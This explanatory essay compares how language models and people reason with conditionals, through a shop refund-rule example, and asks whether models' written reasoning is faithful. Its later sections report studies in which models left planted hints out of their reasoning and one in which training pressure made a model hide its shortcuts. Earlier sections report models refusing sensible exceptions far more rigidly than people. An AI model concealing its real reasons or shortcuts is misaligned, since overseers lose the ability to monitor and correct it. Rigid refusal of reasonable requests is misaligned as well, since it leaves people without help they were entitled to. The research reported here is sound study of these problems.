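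The same mechanism operates with real words, but other parts of the model then bring in knowledge of the world. The researchers found similar patterns in other families of models. They conclude that models learn methods of inference that transfer to new content, but don't learn abstract logical rules. None of the main psychological theories describes people as suppressing a repeated term, though such a process could perhaps underlie one of them.

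Chen and colleagues found that in four models, the facts mattered most in early layers, the logical formula in middle layers and the question in late layers, regardless of their order in the prompt. But they analyzed only problems that the models had answered correctly, so their results can't explain the mistakes, which often make a model look human.

Bertolazzi and colleagues studied models' tendency to mistake believability for validity. To find a direction that represents validity in a model's internal states, they took the difference between its average state for arguments it called valid and its average state for those it called invalid. They found a direction for true and false statements in the same way. The two directions had a cosine similarity of roughly 0.5 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Adding the "true" direction to a model's internal states could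 make it call an invalid argument valid. Across models and prompts, the bias was larger when the two directions were more similar.

This is good evidence about why these models make the mistake, but it doesn't show that people make it for the same reason. Psychologists often attribute the human bias to a quick intuitive judgment that slower reasoning can correct. Chain of thought also reduced the models' bias, but the two directions stayed about as similar as before, and the researchers can't yet explain why the bias shrank.

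Psychologists also still disagree about how people draw conditional inferences, so there is no agreed human process for a model to match.

### Evidence about people, or a different kind of system?

We can learn something about people from models even if the two reason differently. Since the 1980s, some cognitive scientists have argued that neural networks without built-in logic could never account for logical thought. A network that learns logical rules as well as people do is evidence against that claim. Roman Feiman, who co-wrote the rule-learning study, said the results had changed his mind in The Brown Daily Herald's article *LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find*.

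David Badre, a cognitive scientist who wasn't involved, went further and told the newspaper that the results suggest models rely on similar underlying computations. Jake Russin, a researcher in the same field, was more cautious, noting that predicting human language rewards a model for mimicking human thinking, so it is hard to know whether a match reflects shared principles or imitation. This objection is hard to answer with behavior alone. New test problems don't remove it, because a model can learn how people usually reason without having seen those particular problems.

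McCoy and colleagues argue that we should treat language models as a distinct kind of system, shaped by the task of predicting text. They predicted that models would do better when the correct answer is likely text, even if its likelihood is irrelevant to the task. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. People would presumably find likely sentences easier too, because they can guess some of the words. GPT-4 also did worse when the cipher shifted letters 12 places instead of 13. This is better evidence of a difference between models and people, because someone who knows how to shift letters 13 places should have little more trouble with 12.

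This influence may matter less for conditionals. In Wang and Shi's test, predictability was only weakly related to accuracy. But they measured the predictability of the question rather than the answer, and McCoy and colleagues also found that the input's probability matters less than the output's.

A model's process can differ from a person's without being worse. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a model lacks a real ability just because it doesn't work as people do. A model that learned a general method of addition could add, even if no person used that method, whereas one that had memorized a table of sums could not. The same standard would apply to a model that handles new conditionals correctly by a method no person uses.

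## Is a model more trustworthy if it reasons like a person or like a logician?

Which kind of reasoning is more trustworthy depends on the task, and neither is enough by itself. A model that reasons like a logician is easier to check, but it follows a rule even where the person who wrote it would have wanted an exception. Exceptions are handled better by a model that reasons like a person, but it may also make mistakes that a human reviewer would make too and therefore miss.

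### One refund rule, three readings

Suppose an online shop uses a model to answer customers and instructs it, "If a customer asks within 30 days, issue a refund." On a strict reading, everyone who asks in time gets a refund, and the rule doesn't cover later requests. A model that reads "if" as "if and only if" also refuses everyone who asks later. A model that allows exceptions normally refunds customers who ask in time, but holds the refund if it has a good reason to.

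| Case | Strict | "If and only if" | Open to exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10, nothing unusual | Refund | Refund | Refund |
| Day 10, the receipt looks forged | Refund | Refund | Hold and check |
| Day 45, the customer changed her mind | Not covered | Refuse | Not covered |
| Day 45, a kettle broke under its one-year guarantee | Not covered | Refuse | Not covered |

With the forged receipt, only the reading that allows exceptions gives the result the shop wants. When a customer changes her mind on day 45, "if and only if" works best, because the shop almost certainly meant the 30 days as a limit. But that reading fails with the kettle, because the guarantee is another way to get a refund, much as a textbook was another reason to be in the library in Byrne's experiment.

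Allowing exceptions can also lead to errors. Suppose an honest customer asks to return something on day 10 and mentions that she has returned two other things this year. A model that treats this as a sign of fraud will refuse her request. Several models in the tests of suppression and generics dropped conclusions when given irrelevant facts.

An experienced shop assistant would probably refuse late requests unless the customer was entitled to a refund for another reason, and would hold timely requests that looked fraudulent. This combines two of the readings, which are compatible because "if and only if" covers cases where the antecedent is false, while exceptions matter when it is true.

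### The case for reasoning like a logician

Strict reasoning is easy to check. Suppose the shop's manager wants to know whether the model followed the rule last month. On the strict reading, the only violation is a timely request that didn't lead to a refund, so a short program could find every violation from the dates and outcomes. The "if and only if" reading also counts a refund for a late request as a violation, which the same program could find. If the model may make exceptions, a refusal on day 10 could be correct, so the manager has to read the model's reason and judge whether it was good enough.

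The other argument is that logic doesn't depend on content. A customer with a moving story and one who writes rude emails get the same answer if they ask on the same day. Dishonest customers also have less to gain from learning which stories work.

Models only partly meet this ideal. They can accept an invalid argument because its conclusion is believable, and the leading models of 2024 gave contradictory answers to equivalent questions. Newer reasoning models come closer to it.

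However, even a perfect logician would pay the customer with the forged receipt. Similarly, in the conversations about default rules, GPT-5.1 rarely gave up a conclusion after a new fact had defeated it. The strict reading therefore suits a rule whose author has already listed the exceptions, and it is better suited to the manager's audit than to the model that talks to customers.

### Knowing when nothing follows

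A good logician also recognizes when the premises don't settle a question. Read strictly, the instruction implies nothing about a request on day 45, and the model should say so instead of inventing a policy.

Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) tested this ability in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*. They call a model honest if it answers only when the answer follows from the premises and abstains otherwise, a narrower idea than not lying. One of their two sets of problems is about restaurant prices. The model is told that a crab cake costs 17 dollars and how the prices of various dishes are related, and it has to work out the price of another dish. In half of the problems, the researchers removed a relation needed to work out the price, so the correct answer was "Unknown".

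The other set uses chains of inferences such as MP and MT, and the model has to classify a conclusion as valid or invalid. The researchers made half of the conclusions invalid by deleting or altering a premise or changing the conclusion, sometimes by reversing an "if". A model that treats "if" as "if and only if" would probably accept a reversed conclusion.

They first tested three small open-weight models with between 0.6 and 3 billion parameters. On price problems that had an answer, accuracy fell almost to zero once the chain was longer than six steps. On price problems without an answer, two of the models did badly at every length, while the third, Qwen3-1.7B, did moderately well on small problems but not on larger ones. On the logic problems, the accuracy of the two better models was close to chance by eight steps.

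This was hard to fix with ordinary reinforcement learning. In the method the researchers used, a model attempts each problem several times and learns from the differences between its better and worse attempts, so it has nothing to learn from when every attempt fails. Liu's team therefore added a correct solution to each group of attempts, which made training more stable and improved results on both answerable and unanswerable problems.

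These models are far smaller than the ones a shop would probably use, so their failures are weak evidence about the strongest models of December 2026. The scoring also favors strict logic. A model trained to abstain whenever a conclusion doesn't strictly follow might answer "unknown" to the customer who changed her mind on day 45. That answer would be logically correct, but it would be poor service if the shop meant the 30 days as a limit.

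A model may also need to question what it has been told. Suppose a customer writes that she bought a coat last week, but her receipt is two months old. If the model relies on her message, it will conclude by modus ponens that she should get a refund. Classical logic alone can't identify the problem, because contradictory premises entail every conclusion, including that she should get the refund and that she shouldn't.

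In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 1,200 mathematics problems with deliberate flaws. In some problems, one premise contradicts another. In one example, a library has 50 books, of which half are in English, 10% are in German and the rest are in Spanish, but a later sentence gives the German share as 20%. One response ignored the later sentence and answered that there were 20 Spanish books. A better one pointed out the contradiction, assumed that the later figure was right and answered 15. Other problems contradict something that follows from the premises, or include a partly worked solution with a mistake.

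Each flawed problem came in two versions, one with an instruction to check the premises for errors and one without. The table shows how often eight of the models correctly reported the flaw.

| Model | No instruction to check | Instruction to check |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2% | 77.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning on | 35.3% | 70.1% |
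| Qwen3-235B, reasoning off | 24.7% | 70.0% |
| o3-mini | 14.4% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% |
| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini reported the fewest flaws of all 15 models. With it, o4-mini reported the second most, so it evidently could find most of them. Turning on reasoning made all three sizes of Qwen3 between 6 and 11 points more likely to report a flaw unprompted, but it didn't help when the models were told to check. Li and colleagues also report that some reasoning models identified a contradiction in their reasoning but left it out of their answer.

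All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The rates cover only flawed problems, so they don't show how often the instruction leads a model to find fault with a sound one. Still, the results suggest that a shop should add "check that the dates agree" to its refund rule, which is easy to do.

### The case for reasoning like a person

The best argument for human-like reasoning is that people write instructions for readers who will understand what they mean. A shop doesn't mention forged receipts in its instructions because any sensible employee would know what to do about them.

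*Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) tests a case very close to the refund example. A shirt company accepts returns only if the shirt is in its original condition, and a customer wants to return one that was torn when it arrived. Of the people asked, 72.7% would process the return, mostly because the damage wasn't the customer's fault. Models refused the vast majority of the time.

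The study compared 303 people with 13 models in six scenarios, each with ten versions in which the rule was broken to a different degree. In one, a friend who needs flour for a birthday cake has asked you not to spend more than $10, and the flour costs $10.01. Nearly all the people (92.3%) would buy it. GPT-4o refused even after the researchers told it to judge by the consequences, because the friend might feel their instructions hadn't been respected.

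People also cared about how far a case fell outside the rule. Most (59.6%) would approve a delivery 0.01 miles beyond the delivery radius, but 90.6% would refuse one 15 miles beyond it. Models mostly refused both. OpenAI's models were significantly stricter than people in all 60 versions, Claude models in 58, Llama models in 55 and Gemini models in 48.

This is good evidence that the models were more rigid than people, but it isn't clear that the models were always wrong. The shirt policy contains the words "only if", so it literally requires a refusal. A shirt that arrived torn is also arguably still in its original condition, in which case no exception is needed. The participants also had nothing to lose by being generous. In Kirby's experiment on the drinking age, people changed which customers they checked when their own jobs were at stake. An employee might likewise be stricter than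 a volunteer imagining the job.

Training can reduce this rigidity. DiSorbo and colleagues trained OpenAI models on just 50 human decisions with explanations, and the models became more like people even in scenarios unrelated to the training. Asking for a chain of thought helped only slightly.

Even models that reason rigidly can take a rule's purpose into account. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, asked 115 people and four models whether characters had broken a rule. In one scenario, a restaurant bans dogs so that unruly pets won't disturb its customers. A blind man's well-trained guide dog violates the rule's wording but not its purpose, while a naughty monkey does the reverse. Both wording and purpose influenced the judgments of people and of every model. The same was true of scenarios the researchers wrote after the models'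 training data ended, so the models weren't just repeating published answers.

Both studies tested GPT-4o. It took a rule's purpose into account when judging whether someone had broken the rule, but it would not exceed a spending limit by one cent to buy flour. A plausible explanation is that training models to follow instructions makes them less likely to depart from the wording, even when they can identify a good reason for an exception.

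Human-like reasoning also has features a shop wouldn't want. In the restaurant study, GPT-4o's ratings varied about half as much as people's, and customers in the same situation would surely prefer the more consistent judge. More than a quarter of people would refuse to take back the torn shirt, so telling a model to do what a person would do doesn't settle that case. A model that drew MT as unreliably as people do would also be a poor choice for keeping the shop's accounts. Human-like reasoning is useful because it helps a model understand what people mean, which doesn't require copying their mistakes.

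### Accuracy and predictability

A model can be accurate without being predictable, and a shop may need predictability more. Suppose the shop gets 1,000 refund requests, and its payment software flags 100 of the receipts as probable forgeries. The model should hold those 100 requests. Model A reads the rule strictly and pays them all, but it handles the other 900 correctly, so it is 90% accurate. Model B is 95% accurate, but its 50 mistakes follow no pattern, so the shop can't predict which requests it will get wrong.

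Staff with time to check 100 decisions can check the flagged receipts and correct every mistake model A makes. If they check 100 of model B's decisions at random, they should expect to find five mistakes and miss 45. The less accurate model is safer here, provided the staff know its weakness.

People often don't know a model's weaknesses. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples in which someone saw how a model had answered one question and predicted how it would do on another. They argue that developers should measure a model's performance on the questions people choose to give it:

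performance = Σ h(x|f) t(x, f(x))

Here h(x|f) is the fraction of the questions people give model f that are question x, and t is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose two models can both do arithmetic, and the second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. If people trust the first model only with arithmetic, it gets every question right. Someone who sees the second solve a multivariable calculus problem may trust it with all three kinds of question, and if there are equal numbers of each, it gets only two-thirds right.

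Vafa and colleagues found that where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people chose for them, because a short interaction made people overconfident. A manager who sees a model explain consumer law well might similarly assume that it will handle a one-line refund rule sensibly.

People can predict a system well once they have the right idea of how it works. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026), participants whose mental model of an algorithm fully agreed with its real objective predicted its behavior with 97.5% accuracy. Finding the right mental model was harder. This favors a language model that reads refund rules strictly, since "it does exactly what the rule says" is a short and accurate description. "It does what a reasonable assistant would do" is just as short, but it is less useful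 for prediction because reasonable assistants disagree about how to handle torn shirts.

A system can be predictable without resembling a person. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, point out that calculators are very unlike people, yet we rely on them without hesitation. They had 577 people watch an AI tool draw ten diagrams and then bid for the chance to use it, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. People who saw one error bid 27 cents on average, and those who saw five bid 21 cents. Bids averaged 23 cents when the errors were on simple diagrams, where a person would rarely fail, and 25 cents when they were on complex ones, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. So in this setting at least, people didn't much mind if the tool failed where a person rarely would.

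Human-like mistakes may be easier to anticipate, but they can be harder for a human reviewer to notice. Suppose a model and a reviewer are each wrong about 10% of cases. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about 1% of cases. If they are wrong about the same cases, the reviewer will catch none of the model's mistakes. When a model cites the 30-day rule to refuse a refund for the broken kettle on day 45, a reviewer who also reads "if" as "if and only if" may well approve the refusal. Most people in the experiments on conditional perfection read offers that way.

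Models and people share some mistakes. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found similar inconsistencies in the everyday reasoning of people and 46 open-weight models. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found that models' errors fell into much the same categories as people's, although the order of the tasks affected models less. According to *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), fluent prose and citations can keep human evaluators from noticing a model's factual mistakes.

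None of these experiments shows whether people are worse at catching the mistakes about conditionals that they tend to make themselves. Researchers could test this fairly easily by showing reviewers some refunds that a model wrongly refused because it read "if" as "if and only if", and others that it wrongly paid because it read "if" strictly. They could then count how many of each the reviewers caught.

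### Choosing a standard and stating it

On a third view, a trustworthy model uses the standard that suits the task and says which one it used. It would apply strict logic when auditing last month's refunds but allow exceptions when answering customers. It might tell the customer with the suspicious receipt, "You asked in time, but I need to check your receipt before I can pay."

This position seems the best of the three, though current models only partly achieve it. In Ozeki and colleagues' test, some reasoning models switched to everyday judgment when told to, but gpt-oss-120b often didn't. Stating the standard helps only if the model actually used it, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

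It also matters who chooses the standard. If the model chooses afresh in every conversation, the manager can't predict what it will do. Developers have begun to address this in model specifications, which are public documents about how their models should behave. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) report in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that there is still little independent guidance on writing them.

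OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models should use good judgment where their instructions don't address a situation, while staying faithful to what people intend. It treats instructions as usually the clearest sign of what people value. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. In the refund example, the shop is the developer and the customer is the user, so the customer can't cancel the shop's policy by telling the model to ignore it.

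OpenAI's new Model Spec, as quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), warns against following instructions only literally, because that fails in cases nobody anticipated. It also warns against privately deciding what someone "really" wants, because the model would then be substituting its own judgment for theirs. A model can predict what a person would decide on reflection, but it shouldn't treat that prediction as a decision the person has already made.

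For the forged receipt, this suggests holding the refund and asking the manager. Paying would take the instruction too literally, and refusing outright would assume that the manager had already decided. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) adds that models should prefer actions they can reverse, which is another reason to wait. The shop can still pay the refund tomorrow, but it may never recover money from a fraudster.

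Harder cases lie in between. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on day 31 because the shop's website was down on day 30. Most people would probably grant it, as they did with the flour, but the models that DiSorbo and colleagues tested would probably refuse. Asking the manager is safe, but a shop that must answer many such questions loses much of the benefit of using a model. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

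A specification also describes how a model is meant to behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect its new specification, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). The shop should therefore test its model on the four cases in the table.

The shop can also write a better rule. In its March article, OpenAI argues that explicit rules make a model's behavior more predictable because they replace many separate judgments. The shop could write, "If a customer asks within 30 days, issue a refund, unless the receipt looks forged. Send suspicious receipts and all later requests to the manager." All three readings now give the same result in all four cases, although the manager has more requests to handle, including the one from the customer whose website failed on day 30. No rule will cover everything, and OpenAI doesn't expect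 explicit rules to do so.

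## Does a model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

A model's written reasoning only partly shows how it reached its answer. On easy questions, reasoning models often reach an answer early but keep writing as if the answer were still open. The answer seems to depend more on the written reasoning when the question is hard.

A model's written reasoning is readable if a person can follow it, valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Having one of these properties doesn't guarantee having another.

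Suppose a model is shown four cards, A, K, 2 and 7, and asked which ones to turn over to test the rule "If a card has an A on one side, it does not have a 2 on the other side." It chooses the A and the 2, and explains that only a card with both an A and a 2 would break the rule, so the other cards don't need checking. This explanation is readable and valid, but the model may have chosen those cards because the rule names them, and then written an explanation that fits. In that case, the faithful explanation would be "I chose the cards that the rule mentions", which is just as readable but is not a valid reason for the choice.

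Taking the "not" out of the rule can help show whether a model looks for cards that could break the rule or just matches the cards the rule names. Reading its explanation more closely can't. A model that looks for cards that could break the rule will switch to the A and the 7, while a model that matches will still choose the A and the 2. In Abe and colleagues' test, Gemma 3 27B chose almost the same cards with and without the "not". It had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so there was no explanation to compare with its choices.

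### How people explain their choices

Wason and Evans ran this comparison on people in 1975. Lucas (2007), in *Relevance and Rationalisation in the Wason Selection Task*, describes how participants were given a rule like "If A, then 3", then one like "If A, then not 3", and justified their choices each time. They tended to choose the A and 3 cards for both rules, but their explanations changed. They talked about proving the first rule true, but when the rule contained "not", they talked about proving it false, as if they had suddenly understood the logic of the task.

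Wason and Evans concluded that people had chosen the cards because of an unconscious tendency to match, and had used conscious reasoning only to justify their choices. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers told different groups that different solutions were correct and asked people to justify the one they were given. People tended to find reasons for whichever solution they got, and were generally very confident in those reasons.

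The explanations people gave in the 1975 study may have been accurate reports of what they were thinking, even though those thoughts didn't determine which cards they chose. People may have thought about a card with both an A and a 3, and noticed that it would support the plain rule and break the other one.

Evans later argued that people think only about cards that seem relevant, and that this thinking merely justifies choosing them. If so, people should spend longer on the cards they choose. He found this in 1996 by asking people to point a mouse at the card they were considering, but a critic objected that the method could produce the result. Lucas tracked people's eye movements instead and still found the difference, although it was always small. When she had people think aloud, they said more about both sides of the cards they chose than about the cards they rejected. Her seven experiments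 had only 30 to 34 participants each.

Reasoning can still influence which cards people choose, even if they look longer at some cards than others. In *Do people reason on the Wason selection task?*, Evans and Ball (2010) reanalyzed an earlier set of eye-tracking data. People looked for about equally long at the cards that matching favors, but they chose those cards much more often when logic favored them too. If attention alone determined the choice, they should have chosen these cards about equally often. So attention seems to be necessary but not sufficient for choosing a card, and reasoning also affects the choice. Evans now accepts that conscious reasoning influences the choices, which considerably weakens his original claim. People's explanations can apparently be partly a record of how they decided and partly a justification.

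### The strategies that models write out

People thinking aloud about a logic problem tend to use a few recognizable strategies, and so do models. In *Comparing Inferential Strategies of Humans and Large Language Models in Deductive Reasoning*, Mondorf and Plank (2024) tested five small open-weight models from 2023 on twelve problems about colored marbles in a box. Van der Henst and colleagues had given people the same problems in 2002. Each model answered every problem five times, and two annotators labeled the strategies and judged whether the reasoning was sound.

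A model that follows a supposition assumes something, such as that there is a blue marble, and traces what else must be in the box. A model that builds a chain links conditionals so that the consequent of each is the antecedent of the next. The compound strategy combines two premises into a new statement, then combines that with another premise. The symbolic strategy uses formulas or truth tables. The first four columns below show how often people and models used each strategy, as a share of all the strategies they used.

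| | Supposition | Chain | Compound | Symbolic | Correct answers | Sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 21% | 25% | 19% | 0% | 100% | not reported |
| Llama 2 70B | 42% | 47% | 3% | 6% | 56.7% | 31.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 11% | 38% | 9% | 55.0% | 25.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50% | 30% | 11% | 3% | 46.7% | 0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 55% | 17% | 9% | 17% | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 36% | 47% | 9% | 0% | 40.0% | 15.0% |

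People's most common strategy, at 34%, was to draw a diagram of the possibilities, which no model did. The people had pen and paper, so this difference may not mean much. The difference in accuracy is more striking, because every person solved every problem, though not always for the right reasons, while the models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Right answers often came with unsound reasoning. Llama 2 7B got 28 of its 60 answers right without producing a single sound argument. Across all five models, 146 of the 300 answers were correct and 58 had sound reasoning, and the correlation between correctness and soundness was 0.45. These figures imply that about 55 answers were both correct and soundly reasoned, so roughly 91 of the 146 correct answers (62%) came with unsound reasoning. Only about three of the 58 sound arguments ended in a wrong answer.

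Bad reasoning can also be easy to read. Llama 2 70B was given three premises: there is a pink marble if and only if there is an olive one; if there is an olive marble, there is a brown one; and there is either a brown marble or a black one, but not both. It had to judge whether it follows that there is either a pink marble or a black one, but not both. The model supposed that there was a pink marble, inferred an olive marble, then a brown one, then no black one, and concluded that the statement was true.

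Every step the model wrote is correct, but it never considered a box without a pink marble. Such a box could contain a brown marble and nothing else. It would then have neither a pink marble nor a black one, so the conclusion doesn't follow. To rule this case out, we would have to infer that there is no brown marble because there is no olive one, which is the fallacy of denying the antecedent. A reader who takes "if" as "if and only if" would see nothing wrong with the answer. People also make the mistake of checking only half of an "either... or".

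These models are old and weak, and recent reasoning models make far fewer errors of this kind. But the study judged only what the models wrote, so it can't show whether a model that wrote out a chain of conditionals got its answer from that chain. Testing better models wouldn't fix this. The checklist that Azin and colleagues applied to explanations about presuppositions has the same limitation. Models learned from text in which people explain themselves, so we would expect their explanations to resemble people's regardless of how the models reached their answers.

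### Planting a reason

Researchers can test faithfulness more directly by asking a model a question with and without a hint that favors a particular answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, faithful reasoning should mention the hint. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a 2025 study by Anthropic found that reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 frequently left out the real influence on their answers. For some kinds of hint, their reasoning was faithful only 25% of the time.

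*Lie to Me* (2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models and six kinds of hint. Unfaithful reasoning appeared in every model family, though to very different degrees. When reasoning, models in every family acknowledged hints based on social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule. Models also mentioned hints more often in their reasoning than in their final answers. This comparison relied on keyword searches, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. The difference fits what Li and colleagues found with flawed mathematics problems. Someone who sees only the answer may therefore miss information that appears in the reasoning.

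Written reasoning that leaves out a hint can still be partly informative. For example, a model might use the hint to decide which option to check first and then actually check it. These tests also measure only whether the reasoning mentions a cause the researchers planted, and most questions have no planted cause.

*Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a stronger version, in which the model sees the whole answer before it writes any reasoning. Developers use this method to produce training material for other models. It closely resembles the follow-up to Wason and Evans's experiment, with a model in place of the participants. Reasoning produced this way doesn't necessarily look worse than reasoning that leads to an answer.

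To detect the difference, Peng and colleagues measured how much seeing the answer reduced a model's uncertainty about each next word or word piece:

influence of the answer = average of [H(next word without the answer) − H(next word with the answer)]

H is the measure of uncertainty that Oaksford and Chater used to calculate the value of turning a card. If the answer has no influence on the text, the result is zero. When Peng and colleagues told a small Qwen3 reasoning model not to reveal the answer until the end, fewer of the answer's words appeared in the reasoning. This made the reasoning look more independent of the answer, but the answer's influence on it increased. They suggest that avoiding an answer requires keeping track of it.

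In ordinary use, nobody hands the model the answer first. But a model could still settle on one before it has written much.

### When does a model settle on an answer?

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They tried three ways of predicting the final answer at many points in the written reasoning.

1. They trained a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal states, to predict the answer.
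2. They cut the reasoning off and made the model answer at once.
3. They showed the text so far to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked which answer, if any, it had settled on.

If the probe can predict the answer long before a reader can, the model has in effect settled on an answer that its text doesn't yet show. To measure this, the researchers compared how quickly the reader's predictions improved as the reasoning went on with how quickly the probe's predictions did, or the answers the model gave when cut off. A value of zero means the two improved at the same rate.

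| | Probe and reader | Cut-off answers and reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, easier questions | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, hard questions | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, easier questions | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, hard questions | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The easier questions mostly required recalling facts, while the hard ones were graduate-level science problems. On the hard questions, the gap almost disappeared for DeepSeek-R1 and shrank by about half for gpt-oss-120b. Stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident cut the text by up to 80% on easier questions and 30% on hard ones, with similar accuracy.

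Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when a model is already confident of an answer but keeps writing without disclosing it. That word may be too harsh, because a person who is sure of an answer may still sensibly check it. The study also found signs that the text wasn't merely performative. Passages in which a model backtracked or had a sudden realization occurred almost entirely in responses where the probe's confidence also shifted a lot. It was less clear that the two happened at the same moment.

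Grice's work on conversation helps explain why a model's written reasoning misleads readers. We expect cooperative speakers to tell us the answer if they already know it, so when a model writes several paragraphs of deliberation, we assume it hasn't reached an answer yet. Boppana and colleagues point out that developers have trained reasoning models to be cooperative in this way only indirectly, if at all.

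Other reasoning models show a similar pattern. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models typically move from passing guesses to a stable, confident answer, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ends. Later steps did not change the answer's probability, and cutting them shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of performance. This casts doubt on whether the later text shows how the model reached its answer, though the earlier text still might.

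In theory, written reasoning should matter more on hard problems. A model's network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in a row before it produces the next word. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that any long enough series of steps must therefore pass through the written text at some point. The text then has to contain information that the model uses. That information could be in a form that people can't decode, but ordinary meanings are more likely because models learn from ordinary language.

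Most of the problems that researchers use to study conditionals are short. In Holliday and colleagues' test, a chain of thought raised Llama 3.1 405B's score by only one point, so the model apparently didn't need to write anything down for most of those questions. Its explanation of a simple modus tollens could be valid and still have had no effect on the answer. Researchers should be more likely to find faithful reasoning in problems that need long chains of inferences, like those Liu and colleagues used. They could test this by cutting the reasoning off at different points in two-step and twelve-step problems.

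### Will written reasoning stay informative?

For now, a model's written reasoning is worth reading. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that checking it for misbehavior can be far more effective than checking only the model's actions and final outputs.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the increase.

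OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models which predict text better after pre-training can also solve more problems without written reasoning. The researchers call their measures imperfect but expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

### Legible, or only easier to read?

A valid argument is useful even if it isn't faithful. Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing how its author thought of it, and the explanation for choosing the A and the 2 justifies that choice whatever led the model to make it. But the explanation could mislead readers about what the model will do next. Anyone who believed it described the model's reasoning would expect the model to choose the A and the 7 once the "not" is removed.

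Writing in the style of logic makes an answer easier to check. It helps readers understand the model only if the explanation also predicts how the model answers other questions, which it sometimes does. One of the reasoning models that Ozeki and colleagues tested justified an odd inference by citing the definition of the material conditional. A model that relies on this definition should also accept other inferences of the same form, and the reasoning models in that test accepted nearly all of them. This is some evidence that the models used the definition, although a model could also accept such inferences out of habit and add the definition afterward.

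Checking validity helps less with defeasible inferences. Suppose the online shop's model refuses a refund on day 10 and explains that the receipt looks forged. A proof can't settle whether that reason was good enough, and the manager also needs to know whether it was the real reason. If the model actually refused because the customer's email was rude, its explanation will mislead the manager about how it will treat the next rude customer.

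She can find out more by changing the case than by rereading the explanation. If she makes the email polite, keeps the same receipt, and the model now pays, the explanation left out something that mattered. If she keeps the original email but supplies a clean receipt, and the model still refuses, the receipt can't have been the whole reason.
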